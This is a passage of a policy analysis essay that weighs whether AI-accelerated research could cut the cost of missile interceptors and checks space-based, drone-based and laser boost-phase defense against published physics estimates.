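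AI would also have to become good at hardware design, which Pimpale calls more speculative than software, since current models often make mistakes in physical and visual reasoning. But Pimpale argues that AI's abilities have grown at roughly the same rate in different fields, and that AI companies have begun to train their models in electrical engineering and 3D design. If AI does become good at hardware design, one engineer could do the work of many by handing most of it to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The engineer would still run the experiments, so this wouldn't require better robots.

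A GMD interceptor, for example, cost about $70 million in 2011. Pimpale guesses that a company like SpaceX could build it for perhaps a quarter of that without AI, and that AI could bring the price down to about $3 million. The silo costs another $21 million and would hardly get cheaper, because most of that is construction labor and materials. Even with these savings, Pimpale thinks a defense against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal is probably still implausible, and claims only that cheap interceptors could stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

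### How much cheaper an interceptor could get

The Rocket Lab and Firefly figures alone don't support a tenfold saving. If AI made everything except the direct costs free, the companies would still pay the remaining 31% to 51%, so their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, the direct costs would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share f of the cost becomes s times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

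1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

For example, if AI reduces 70% of the cost by a factor of ten, the total cost falls by a factor of only 2.7. The same formula applies to time, and Pimpale accepts the implication that research would eventually have to wait for experiments, however capable the AI.

The star tracker example is probably the best answer to this objection, because it suggests that many of a company's direct costs pay for its suppliers' research. That may well be true, but AI would then have to lower prices at every supplier, including any that face no competition and can keep the savings.

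Cheaper research and development also saves less per interceptor when more are built. A $2 billion development program adds $45 million to the price of each interceptor if the Pentagon buys 44 of them, but only $200,000 if it buys 10,000. Lower development costs would therefore help most with small, specialized programs such as GMD. For a defense with thousands of interceptors, the cost of factories, labor and materials would matter much more.

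Pimpale expresses the goal as a cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to counter one added missile divided by what the attacker spent on it. In a simple example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the ratio would fall to a tenth. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would only lower the ratio to one, with both sides spending the same amount. The estimate that 100,000 orbiting interceptors might cost about $20 billion also depends on very large savings of this kind.

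### Others who expect AI to upset deterrence

Some people who work on nuclear weapons also expect AI to disrupt defense planning, though they say much less about interceptors. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It notes that the new American ICBM and the new missile submarines are expected to stay in service until late in the century. Planners chose them by estimating what science would make possible in that time, and the paper argues that AI makes such estimates unreliable. One of its examples is that ICBMs would make less sense if someone achieved the goals of SDI.

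As evidence, they describe advances that an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have expected much later. By about 2023, AI had found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken researchers 160 years at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Much of modern weapons design relies on similar physics simulations.

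Generous and colleagues also explain that AI should help most with problems where it can try many long-shot ideas. Paying a team of mathematicians to try one such idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI attempt is worth making even if it is a million times less likely to succeed, but only if someone can check cheaply whether it has succeeded.

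Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that AI will undermine deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible but far from obvious. Nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines with no network connection to hack, and physics limits how far a submarine's noise carries through churning seawater. A desperate country could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile where it is stored, and interceptors could not stop weapons that are never launched.

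*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise lists AI-steered drones and better intelligence on the positions of missiles and submarines among the threats to deterrence. Destroying weapons before launch would leave fewer for a defense to intercept, but it wouldn't improve the interceptors.

### Four kinds of gain

AI-accelerated research could improve missile defense through better software, cheaper design, cheaper production, or new physics and materials. A claim about AI and missile defense is much easier to judge once it is clear which of these it relies on.

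Better software could arrive first, because the US could install it on interceptors it already owns. Engineers designed the kill vehicles on GMD's current interceptors in the 1990s, and Pimpale notes that their performance depends heavily on software. Much better software would make the same 44 interceptors hit more often in tests, though it couldn't recover information that the sensors never collected. Raising each interceptor's kill probability from 55% to 80% would increase the chance of stopping all ten missiles in a single-warhead attack, with four shots at each and no decoys, from 66% to 98%.

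The Pentagon canceled its new kill vehicle in 2019 and is still waiting for the next GMD interceptor. If design were very cheap, it could develop several kill vehicles at once, drop the bad ones, and replace the best one every year or two. It could also explore lighter designs. The Multiple Kill Vehicle program looked at kill vehicles weighing as little as 10 pounds, and Pimpale calculates that a rocket could in theory carry dozens of small ones that together weigh as much as one nuclear warhead.

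If production became cheaper, contracts would show prices of a few million dollars per interceptor and deliveries in the thousands. Pimpale calls cheaper production the largest technical uncertainty. Skilled workers know how to build complicated things to a consistent quality, but much of what they know has never been written down, so AI might design a cheap interceptor years before any factory could make a hundred thousand of them.

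New physics or materials could shift limits that better software and factories don't affect, such as the energy in a kilogram of propellant or the faintest object an infrared detector can pick up. An interceptor that must change its speed by 6 km per second, with exhaust leaving at 2.8 km per second, weighs 8.5 times as much at launch as when its propellant runs out. Exhaust that was 10% faster would reduce that ratio to seven. This would be a large advance in rocket chemistry, but it would only make the interceptor lighter or somewhat faster, and the enemy's missile would still burn out just as soon. Such breakthroughs are also the hardest to forecast, and Pimpale doesn't rely on them.

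### How much AI has sped up research so far

AI companies have the best measurements of AI-accelerated research, mostly from their own work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every workday of human labor. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

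OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents' performance also varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they failed 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment.

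These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much faster research advances. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress itself at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, AI help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The overall figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

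A company with some of the best AI in the world, whose experiments run on computers, has roughly doubled its pace, which is a lot for one year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Nobody has shown a comparable effect on the cost of building rockets, though Pimpale's forecast leaves about a decade for one to appear.

AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, including formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

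Generous and colleagues expect AI to do well in fields like mathematics, because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Testing a new interceptor, by contrast, requires building it and firing it at a realistic target, and the US can't be sure what a Russian decoy looks like.

### What carries over to hardware

Chip design is among the best-documented cases of AI improving hardware in 2026. OpenAI reported in November that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes similar work with the chipmaker AMD. PPA combines a chip's power use, performance and area. Ferreira also reported that a year's worth of chip development took less than five months.

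Gains like these could directly improve the electronics of a kill vehicle. Chip designers have excellent simulators, so AI can try thousands of variants and quickly identify the better ones. Engineers simulate rocket motors and infrared sensors too, but it is harder to predict how propellant will age in a silo or how a sensor will behave after the shock of launch. Motor problems delayed Lockheed Martin's work on the new GMD interceptor by 18 months, and it isn't clear how much of that delay better design software would have prevented.

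The public evidence on AI-designed engines and optics is thinner. Generous and colleagues mention that NASA has begun to use AI to design complex engineered systems, and that some of the results are strange enough to be called "alien." The 400,000 new compounds they cite are weaker evidence than they appear, because an AI system has only calculated that they should be stable. Someone still has to make each one, measure its properties and find a use for it.

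AI may help sooner by improving the programs engineers use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AI agents rewrote a genetics program, cutting one computation from 1,610 seconds to 27 and making the results more accurate. Similar gains in interceptor simulations would let engineers try many more designs. However, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence. In a missile defense, such a mistake could stay hidden until a war and would affect every interceptor.

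### If the other side has AI too

Pimpale assumes that one country has a large lead in AI, so that its costs fall while its enemy's stay the same. But Pimpale estimated that the United States was only about seven months ahead of China, and was very unsure which country would end up ahead. The lead could grow, because better AI helps build still better AI, and because governments may stop researchers from taking secrets with them when they change companies. It could also reverse, since China has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centers.

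A seven-month US lead would help missile defense only a little. Suppose AI halved the cost of aerospace hardware every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, and China got the same savings seven months after the US. China would then pay about 1.5 times what it would pay without the delay, so a cost-exchange ratio of ten would fall only to 6.7. The ratio would fall to one only if China were more than three years behind.

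The defender might gain something even without a lead. ICBMs are a mature technology, and Goldstein and Salib point out that these missiles can work with equipment familiar to engineers in the 1950s. AI may lower their cost less than it lowers the cost of interceptors, which are more complicated and are built in tiny numbers. But an attacker could also use AI to design better decoys, and Russia and China have already paid for their existing missiles.

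Russia has no significant AI industry. Pimpale expects it to rely on openly available models several years behind the best, which would make it the most exposed of the large nuclear powers. The US lead over Russia may be smaller than that. Generous and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models were not far behind the AI companies' own, and China might decide to help Russia.

If one country gained a large lead, its rival could build more missiles, sabotage the leading country's AI development or try to negotiate limits. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would have much reason to accept a treaty. The rival could also react long before any new defense worked, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to enlarge its arsenal and prepare to launch on warning.

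A large US research lead is easiest to assume against North Korea, which has no strong AI industry and perhaps ten ICBMs. But the US can already outspend North Korea many times over, and the main doubt about GMD has been whether it can tell warheads from decoys, rather than money.

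## Checking whether interceptors can reach missiles during boost

A defense that hits missiles while their motors are still burning doesn't have to tell warheads from decoys. Wilkening (2004), in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, says that countermeasures are also harder to devise for this phase than for midcourse. If AI-accelerated research could make boost-phase defense work, the US would have much less need to solve the decoy problem that has troubled GMD.

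Interceptors have little time to reach a missile during boost. According to *BPI Executive Summary and Findings*, which summarizes a 2003 American Physical Society study, boost-phase defense depends on how long the attacking missile burns and how fast the interceptor flies. A few equations are enough to check a proposal against those two numbers. Wright (2026) does this for orbiting interceptors in *Space-based Missile Defense*.

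### The time budget

Wright's example is a missile with a range of 10,000 km that burns solid propellant for 180 seconds. Solid-propellant missiles accelerate faster and burn out sooner than liquid-propellant ones, which burn for four or five minutes. American and Russian solid-propellant missiles burn out in about three minutes, and analysts believe China's do too. North Korea's older Hwasong-15 uses liquid propellant, but its newer Hwasong-18 uses solid and seems to burn out in slightly less than three minutes.

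| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Satellites can reliably detect the missile |
| 45 seconds | The defense has a firing solution |
| 75 seconds | The interceptor launches, if commanders have 30 seconds to decide |
| 175 seconds | Last useful moment to hit the missile |
| 180 seconds | Burnout |

Satellites can't detect the missile until it has climbed to about 7 km, above most dense cloud. They must then track it for around 15 seconds before the defense can estimate where an interceptor could meet it (a "firing solution"). The 30 seconds of decision time are for working out whether the rocket is an attack, a test or a satellite launch, because the defender has so few interceptors within range that wasting one would be a serious loss.

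The interceptor has to hit the missile before burnout because the missile gains speed very quickly at the end of its boost. Wright's missile still flies about 8,000 km if its thrust stops four seconds early, far enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. Wright's five-second cutoff favors the defense, since protecting Alaska would require a hit about 12 seconds before burnout. Even a successful hit probably leaves the warhead intact. The warhead then falls short of its target and may explode where it lands, which for a North Korean missile could be in China, Russia or Canada.

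The interceptor therefore has 100 seconds to reach the missile, or 130 seconds if it launches with no decision time.

### From time to speed

The distance an interceptor must fly depends on how the defender arranges its satellites. In the more favorable of Wright's two arrangements, 2,000 satellites orbit at an altitude of 300 km, in 20 nearly polar orbits that each hold 100 satellites spaced 420 km apart. To leave no gaps at latitudes above 25 degrees, which include all of Russia and North Korea and nearly all of China, each interceptor must cover a circle with a radius of about 500 km. The missile burns out 100 km below the satellites, so an interceptor must fly at most about 510 km to reach it.

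An interceptor that reached full speed instantly would need to fly at 5.1 km per second to cover 510 km in 100 seconds. A real one has to accelerate first. If it accelerates at a steady rate a and then coasts, the speed V it needs to cover a distance d in a time t is

V = at(1 − √(1 − 2d/(at²))).

Wright assumes the interceptor accelerates at 15 g, or 147 meters per second squared. If it has 100 seconds to reach the missile, its rocket must add 6.6 km per second, which takes the first 45 seconds. If it has 130 seconds, 4.4 km per second is enough. The interceptor already orbits at almost 8 km per second, but that motion only carries it along its track, so the rocket has to supply the speed that moves it away from the track.

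### From speed to mass

A rocket's velocity change is the total change of speed it can produce, and it determines how much propellant the rocket must carry. The rocket equation gives the relation:

mass before burning / mass after burning = e^(velocity change / exhaust speed).

Wright starts with a kill vehicle that weighs 30 kg without propellant or tanks. Thrusters and their plumbing make up nearly half of that, and sensors another 6.6 kg. Because a burning missile accelerates and may swerve, the kill vehicle must be able to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second to correct its course. Its exhaust leaves at 2.9 km per second, so the rocket equation gives a ratio of fueled to empty mass of about 2.4. Tanks, leftover propellant and fuel to keep the vehicle pointed the right way raise the ratio to 3.2, so the fueled kill vehicle weighs 95 kg.

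The booster then has to accelerate those 95 kg to 6.6 km per second. Wright assumes two stages that each supply half the speed, with an exhaust speed of 2.75 km per second. Each stage multiplies the mass by e^(3.3/2.75), or 3.3, and the weight of the casing raises that to 4.3. Two stages multiply it by almost 19, which brings the interceptor to 1,775 kg. Wright adds 40% to the mass for a "lifejacket", which supplies power and shelter in orbit and stays behind when the interceptor leaves.

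| Decision time | Time to reach the missile | Speed needed | Interceptor | Whole satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 6.6 km per second | 1,775 kg | 2,490 kg |
| None | 130 seconds | 4.4 km per second | 610 kg | 855 kg |

Because mass grows exponentially with speed, 30 seconds of human deliberation nearly triple the weight of every satellite.

The defender could also aim to hit the missile just after burnout, before it releases its warheads and decoys. If the missile took 30 seconds after burnout to release them, the interceptor would gain 35 seconds, because it would no longer have to hit five seconds before burnout. Wright's satellites would then weigh 745 kg with decision time and 500 kg without. Sources disagree about how much extra time there is. CSIS counts up to 100 seconds after burnout as a useful window and cites a 2011 report by the Defense Science Board,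 a panel that advises the Pentagon. Wright cites the same report as finding that missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds. Both can be right, because a missile that aims several warheads at separate targets takes longer than one with a single warhead. But an attacker who expected such a defense would release the warheads and decoys sooner. A warhead already at full speed can also still reach the United States, even if it misses its intended target.

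### How many interceptors must be in orbit

An interceptor in low orbit is out of reach of any particular launch site nearly all the time, so a defense must have many interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a given launch. That number is called the absentee ratio.

An interceptor with a reach of 500 km covers a circle of about 785,000 square km. A sphere around the Earth at an altitude of 300 km has about 710 times that area, so if the defender spread its interceptors evenly, roughly one in 710 would be within reach of a missile at any moment. The defender needs more than 710 to be sure of having one within reach, because the circles overlap and the attacker can choose the worst moment. Even with Wright's 2,000 satellites, some places have only one interceptor within reach.

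The absentee ratio falls with the square of the interceptors' reach. If each interceptor could cover 1,000 km, about one in 180 would be within reach of the missile, but each would have to be faster and therefore heavier. The 2003 study looked for the best compromise between the number of interceptors and the mass of each, according to *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004). The system with the lowest total mass needed about 1,600 interceptors, each flying at 4 km per second, to stop one solid-propellant missile from North Korea or Iran.

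The American Physical Society repeated the calculation in 2025 for North Korea's actual missiles. Its estimates assume that every interceptor works perfectly and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. The defense it analyzed would leave Alaska and the northern parts of the other states undefended.

| Missile | Decision time | Interceptors needed for one missile | Interceptors needed for ten launched together |
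|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid) | None | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15 (liquid) | 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid) | None | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid) | 30 seconds | 3,600 | 36,000 |

The last column shows why a salvo, meaning many missiles launched almost together from one area, is so hard for this kind of defense to stop. Each missile needs its own interceptor, and only interceptors that happen to be nearby can reach it. The defender can't keep them over North Korea because they are always moving along their orbits. To have ten within reach there instead of one, it must put ten times as many in orbit.

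The attacker has no reason to launch slowly, because that would give the defense time to recover as new interceptors drift into range after about 200 seconds. At the same ratio, a hundred solid-propellant missiles launched from one region would require 160,000 interceptors with no decision time. Even the weakened second strike that Pimpale has in mind could be a problem, because one surviving Russian submarine firing all 16 of its missiles within three minutes would produce a larger salvo than the one in the table.

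Estimates of constellation size vary widely. CBO's notional system has 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously, according to SpacePolicyOnline. That is about half the American Physical Society's lowest figure for ten Hwasong-18s. CSIS compared earlier studies of defenses against North Korean and Iranian liquid-propellant missiles and found constellations of 240 to 700 interceptors. Much of that spread came from the missile's assumed burn time, which was 240 seconds in some studies and 300 in others. CSIS also found differences that were harder to explain, even between studies with nearly identical interceptors. Agreement within a factor of two or three is therefore probably the best this method can achieve, but none of the studies found that a few dozen interceptors would be enough.

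Wright argues that leaving gaps in coverage to save money would be no better than having no coverage, because satellites follow predictable orbits and any country that can build an ICBM can also track them and launch when a gap is overhead.

This argument seems strongest for a planned first strike, when the attacker can choose when to launch. A country under attack has less freedom to wait, but it might not have to wait long. If each interceptor covered a circle 300 km across that moved at orbital speed, the circle would pass over a launch site in about 40 seconds. If there were gaps between the circles, even a country under attack could usually wait that long for one.

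### Brilliant Swarms

In March 2025 the consulting and engineering company Booz Allen Hamilton announced a system called Brilliant Swarms. Its 1,000 to 2,000 satellites would weigh only 40 to 80 kg each and serve as both sensors and interceptors. They would attack missiles during boost, shortly after burnout, and early in midcourse. One of the presenters was Trey Obering, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2008.

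Wright concludes that satellites this light could not intercept missiles during boost, since the fueled kill vehicle alone would weigh more than the largest of them. Booz Allen's original plan also grouped the satellites in fives, which would help against salvos but leave the groups 2,100 km apart. Each interceptor would then need a reach of 955 km. With 30 seconds of decision time, an interceptor accelerating at 15 g could not reach that far, because it would cover only 735 km even if it accelerated for the whole 100 seconds. With no decision time it could, but each satellite would weigh nearly 20 tons.

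Wright then considered a more favorable case by tripling the mass of the largest satellite to 240 kg. The lifejacket and kill vehicle would leave 76 kg for the booster, enough to change the interceptor's velocity by about 1.45 km per second. If the interceptor fired with no decision time, it could reach missiles within 150 km of the point below it. Two thousand evenly spaced satellites of this kind would cover 23% of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees, and closing the gaps would take about 14,000. Over most of that area, the defense could still engage only one missile at a time.

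Satellites of 40 to 80 kg might be able to attack objects in midcourse, when the satellites would have more time. But they would then face the decoys that interceptors in orbit were supposed to avoid.

Wright had to work from a press conference and a website, and Booz Allen said some of the details might change. The prototype the company is now developing for the Space Force may be much heavier than the satellites it described in 2025. Wright's calculation would apply to any design with a similar number of equally light satellites.

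This doesn't rule out orbiting interceptors altogether. General Guetlein considers them physically effective but questions whether they are affordable, according to Defense Daily. Wright's numbers are compatible with that view, because a 2.5-ton satellite can be built. Placing five interceptors at each point would require 10,000 such satellites, with a total mass of about 25,000 tons. Elon Musk says that SpaceX's Starship will carry 100 tons per flight, so launching them would take about 250 flights. Launching that much mass was impractical in 2003, when Kleppner and colleagues estimated that even a 2,000-ton system would require a five- to tenfold increase in American launch capacity.

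Guetlein has nevertheless become more cautious. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon will not produce a boost-phase layer in space unless it is "affordable and scalable." The absentee ratio makes scaling especially hard.

### Interceptors on land, ships and aircraft

Interceptors stationed near the launch site avoid the absentee ratio. Stationing them close enough isn't realistic for Russia or China, but North Korea is small and has sea on both sides, so most studies of land, sea and air basing focus on it.

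Geography makes interception difficult even there, because missiles bound for the United States fly north over China and Russia, and an interceptor fired from the sea has to chase them from behind. Interceptors based in China or Russia would have a much easier shot, but the US can't count on using either country's territory. Kleppner and colleagues considered using faster interceptors to make up for a bad position. Their fastest ground-based interceptor reached 10 km per second, but it was longer than a Minuteman III, the current American ICBM, and weighed twice as much. They concluded that defending all 50 states against North Korean liquid-propellant missiles might be feasible at the limits of technology, but that defending against solid-propellant missiles was unlikely to be practical.

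The American Physical Society reached a similar result in 2025 for interceptors on drones, using the assumptions in its *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025). To protect the whole continental United States, the defender has to hit a Hwasong-15 within 260 seconds of its launch. The interceptor can leave 65 seconds after that launch at the earliest, so it has 195 seconds to reach the missile. The defender has to hit a Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds, and the interceptor can leave at 45 seconds, so it has only 100 seconds.

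A drone carrying a 5 km per second interceptor could protect even the US Northeast against the Hwasong-15 by flying over a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast. This works only if the interceptor fires with no decision time and North Korean air defenses reach no more than about 100 km offshore. Against a Hwasong-18 launched toward Boston from northern North Korea, the study found no safe place from which the same interceptor could arrive in time.

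CSIS is more optimistic about drones. In its simulations, a drone about 100 km northeast of North Korea fired 50 seconds after the missile's launch. Interceptors averaging 4 km per second hit missiles headed for Washington, D.C., after 154 to 158 seconds, and those averaging 5 km per second hit them after 128 to 140 seconds. Most attempts from the Yellow Sea, on the other side of the country, failed.

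Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies define speed. In the American Physical Society study, the interceptor reaches 5 km per second when its motors burn out, after 50 seconds of acceleration. If it accelerated evenly, it would cover about 375 km in its first 100 seconds. An interceptor that averaged 5 km per second would cover 500 km in that time, which would require a considerably more powerful rocket. The American Physical Society's figures seem the safer guide to what a drone could do against a Hwasong-18. The two studies mostly agree on liquid-propellant missiles, and CSIS calls drones a promising near-term option.

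Ships could also carry interceptors, but the fastest that fit the launch tubes on Navy destroyers reach about 4.5 km per second. The ships would also have to stay in a narrow band of water off North Korea or Russia, and CSIS expects the Navy to resist committing scarce destroyers to this task. Fighter jets with existing air-to-air missiles would have to fly within 100 to 200 km of the launch site, which usually means flying over North Korea.

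So the case for basing interceptors near the launch site, including on the drones that Sankaran and Fetter propose, is strongest for defense against the older of North Korea's two types of ICBM.

### What AI could improve

In Wright's calculation, AI could make the largest saving by eliminating the 30 seconds of decision time. If software could decide to fire as soon as it had a firing solution, the satellite's mass would fall from 2,490 kg to 855 kg without any advance in hardware technology. A government might accept this more readily than it would let a machine launch nuclear weapons, since a mistaken interception would destroy a rocket rather than a city. But the rocket could be on a peaceful space launch, possibly with people on board.

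A faster decision also has to rely on less information about the missile's flight. During the 15 seconds between detection and a firing solution, the missile moves less than 10 km up or sideways, which is too little to show much about what it is or where it is going. By 75 seconds, it has traveled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which reveals whether it uses solid or liquid propellant. Better software could get more out of the early observations, but it can't supply information that depends on the missile's later movements.

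The same limit applies to detection and tracking. CSIS thinks machine learning could help satellites distinguish a missile from ground clutter at infrared wavelengths that pass through cloud, which studies in 2003 and 2012 had assumed was impossible. Sharper sensors would also detect sideways movement sooner, but a missile rises almost vertically at first. In one CBO model, it had moved only 0.6 km sideways after 30 seconds, so a satellite would need to resolve smaller distances than that to determine its direction by then. The American Physical Society also allows that machine learning might lengthen the interceptor's flight time, but nobody has yet quantified by how much.

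By Wright's equations, firing earlier would make the satellite lighter, but still much heavier than those in Booz Allen's plan. The company's presenters suggested that AI-based tracking would let Brilliant Swarms fire very early. If the interceptor left at 35 seconds instead of 45, the satellite would weigh about 730 kg instead of 855 kg. Even if it could leave the instant the missile's motor ignited, with the intercept point already known, the satellite would weigh about 480 kg, six times as much as the heaviest satellite in the plan.

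Firing early can also make interception harder, because the less the defense knows about the missile's path, the more propellant the kill vehicle needs for corrections. Kleppner and colleagues describe a solid-propellant missile that changes its angle of flight by about 20 degrees after 110 seconds and keeps at least 88% of its range. When they included maneuvers like this, the intercept point could lie anywhere in a volume more than 100 km on a side. AI could probably predict ordinary variations in thrust, but it couldn't reliably predict a turn that the attacker had programmed to surprise the defense.

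If better prediction let the kill vehicle manage with a velocity change of 2 km per second instead of 2.5, its fueled weight would fall from 95 kg to about 74 kg. Wright warns that, with current technology, reducing the available velocity change would make the kill vehicle miss more often.

A satellite's mass is proportional to the mass of its kill vehicle, so halving the kill vehicle's mass would halve the satellite's. AI-accelerated design could plausibly make the electronics, structures and thrusters lighter. The infrared sensor is harder to shrink because its optics have to be wide enough to collect light from a faint target, although an interceptor meant only for the boost phase could omit the sensor. For Brilliant Swarms' 80 kg satellites to cover the sky in Wright's better arrangement, the kill vehicle would have to weigh under 3 kg before fueling, even with no decision time. The lightest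 suitable set of four thrusters Wright found on the market weighs 13 kg, though a lighter vehicle would need less thrust.

Lighter parts would also help drones. In the American Physical Society's models, nearly the same rocket brings a 60 kg kill vehicle to 4 km per second and a 35 kg one to 5 km per second. The study did not check whether a kill vehicle that light could hit a missile.

An interceptor must hit the missile as well as reach it. The kill vehicle can use the missile's bright exhaust to locate it to within about 100 meters, according to Kleppner and colleagues. It then has to find the much dimmer body next to the exhaust, probably with a laser sensor, and respond to the missile's changes of course in under a tenth of a second. Better guidance software could help a lot with these tasks, and engineers could install it late in development.

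If all of this went well, the kill vehicle would weigh 15 kg before fueling, need a velocity change of only 2 km per second, and fire with no decision time. The satellite would then weigh about 330 kg, less than a seventh of Wright's figure with decision time. Putting ten interceptors at each of the 2,000 points would take 20,000 satellites with a total weight of about 6,600 tons, or 66 Starship flights. That would be a serious defense against ten of today's solid-propellant missiles, if the interceptors were reliable and the attacker did not attack the satellites. The defender would still need all 20,000 to have ten in the right place, because a satellite at an altitude of 300 km cannot stay over North Korea, and research cannot change that.

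### Boosters that burn out in about a minute

The attacker decides how long its missiles burn, and a shorter burn could cancel everything the defender gained by letting software decide. If Wright's missile burned for 150 seconds instead of 180, an interceptor launched at 45 seconds would have only 100 seconds to reach it, the same as in the earlier case that included decision time. The required satellite would again weigh about 2,490 kg, assuming that the missile burned out at the same altitude.

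If boost lasted 120 seconds, the interceptor would have 70 seconds to reach the missile. Even if it accelerated at 15 g the whole way, it would cover 360 km, so 2,000 evenly spaced satellites would leave gaps however much propellant they carried. The 330 kg satellite's reach would fall from 510 km to about 240 km, so the defender would need more than four times as many of them.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, found much the same with a different model. Missiles with a burn time of about 120 seconds defeated interceptors that flew at 5 km per second from an altitude of 500 km. At 150 seconds, the defender needed more than five times as many satellites to compensate. Faster interceptors helped more than lower orbits, but even at 7 km per second, the attacker could defeat the system without cutting the burn time below 100 seconds.

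According to Wright, Defense Department studies have shown that designers could build ICBMs that burn out even faster, in less than a minute. In the 1980s, American engineers studied a version of a small ICBM called Midgetman that would have burned out after 50 seconds, at an altitude of 80 km. With about 10% more weight, it could also have carried a substantial load of decoys and other penetration aids.

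Against that missile, Wright's interceptor would fail even if it were directly overhead and fired at the moment of ignition. Accelerating at 15 g, it could travel about 150 km in the 45 seconds before the missile burned out, but the missile would burn out 220 km below the interceptor's starting point. If detection and tracking took 25 seconds, the interceptor would have to accelerate at more than 100 g and reach 22 km per second to get to the missile in time. At the exhaust speed Wright assumes, the rocket equation implies that the interceptor would weigh about 3,000 times as much before burning its propellant as after, even if its casing weighed nothing.

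Air friction also limits where interceptors can work, because it would overheat a kill vehicle that uncovered its sensors too low in the atmosphere. Kleppner and colleagues put the minimum altitude for uncovering them at about 70 km. If a missile burned out at 80 km, interceptors could target it only during the last 10 km of its powered climb, which would take a few seconds.

No country is known to have deployed such a missile, probably because none has faced a boost-phase defense that would justify one. Replacing an ICBM force takes many years, so a defender that built its constellation quickly might face missiles that burn for three minutes for some time. But the American Physical Society expects a constellation to take a decade or more to design and build, and an attacker could see it being built. AI-accelerated research might shorten that time, but it could also help the attacker design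 a faster-burning motor.

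## Checking whether lasers could do the job instead

A laser beam crosses 1,000 km in about 0.003 seconds, while Wright's orbiting interceptor needs 100 seconds to cover 500 km. A laser has no rocket to accelerate, and after destroying one missile it can be aimed at the next. Aiming it also requires little prediction of the missile's path. Carter (1984) calculated in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, that a missile moves only about 50 meters while the light travels 4,000 km to reach it.

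The hard part is to keep enough light on one patch of the missile for long enough to burn through its skin.

### Energy and time for each missile

Even a perfect beam from a perfect mirror spreads as it travels. This effect, diffraction, sets the smallest spot a laser can make:

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × range / mirror diameter.

A laser with a wavelength of 1 micrometer (in the near infrared) and a 10-meter mirror makes a spot at 1,000 km with a radius of about 12 cm and an area of about 470 square cm. Carter estimated that a solid-propellant missile designed with a little care can absorb about 10 kilojoules per square cm before it fails. That figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three. If it is right, the laser must deliver 4.7 megajoules, slightly more than the energy in a kilogram of TNT. At 3,000 km the spot has nine times the area, so the laser must deliver 42 megajoules.

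The table assumes that the laser has 100 seconds to shoot and needs one second to turn from one missile to the next. Wright's interceptors also have 100 seconds when commanders take 30 seconds to decide.

| Laser power | Range | Time on each missile | Missiles one laser can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilowatts | 1,000 km | 16 seconds | 6 |
| 300 kilowatts | 3,000 km | 140 seconds | 0 |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 km | 4.7 seconds | 17 |
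| 1 megawatt | 3,000 km | 42 seconds | 2 |
| 20 megawatts | 1,000 km | 0.23 seconds | 81 |
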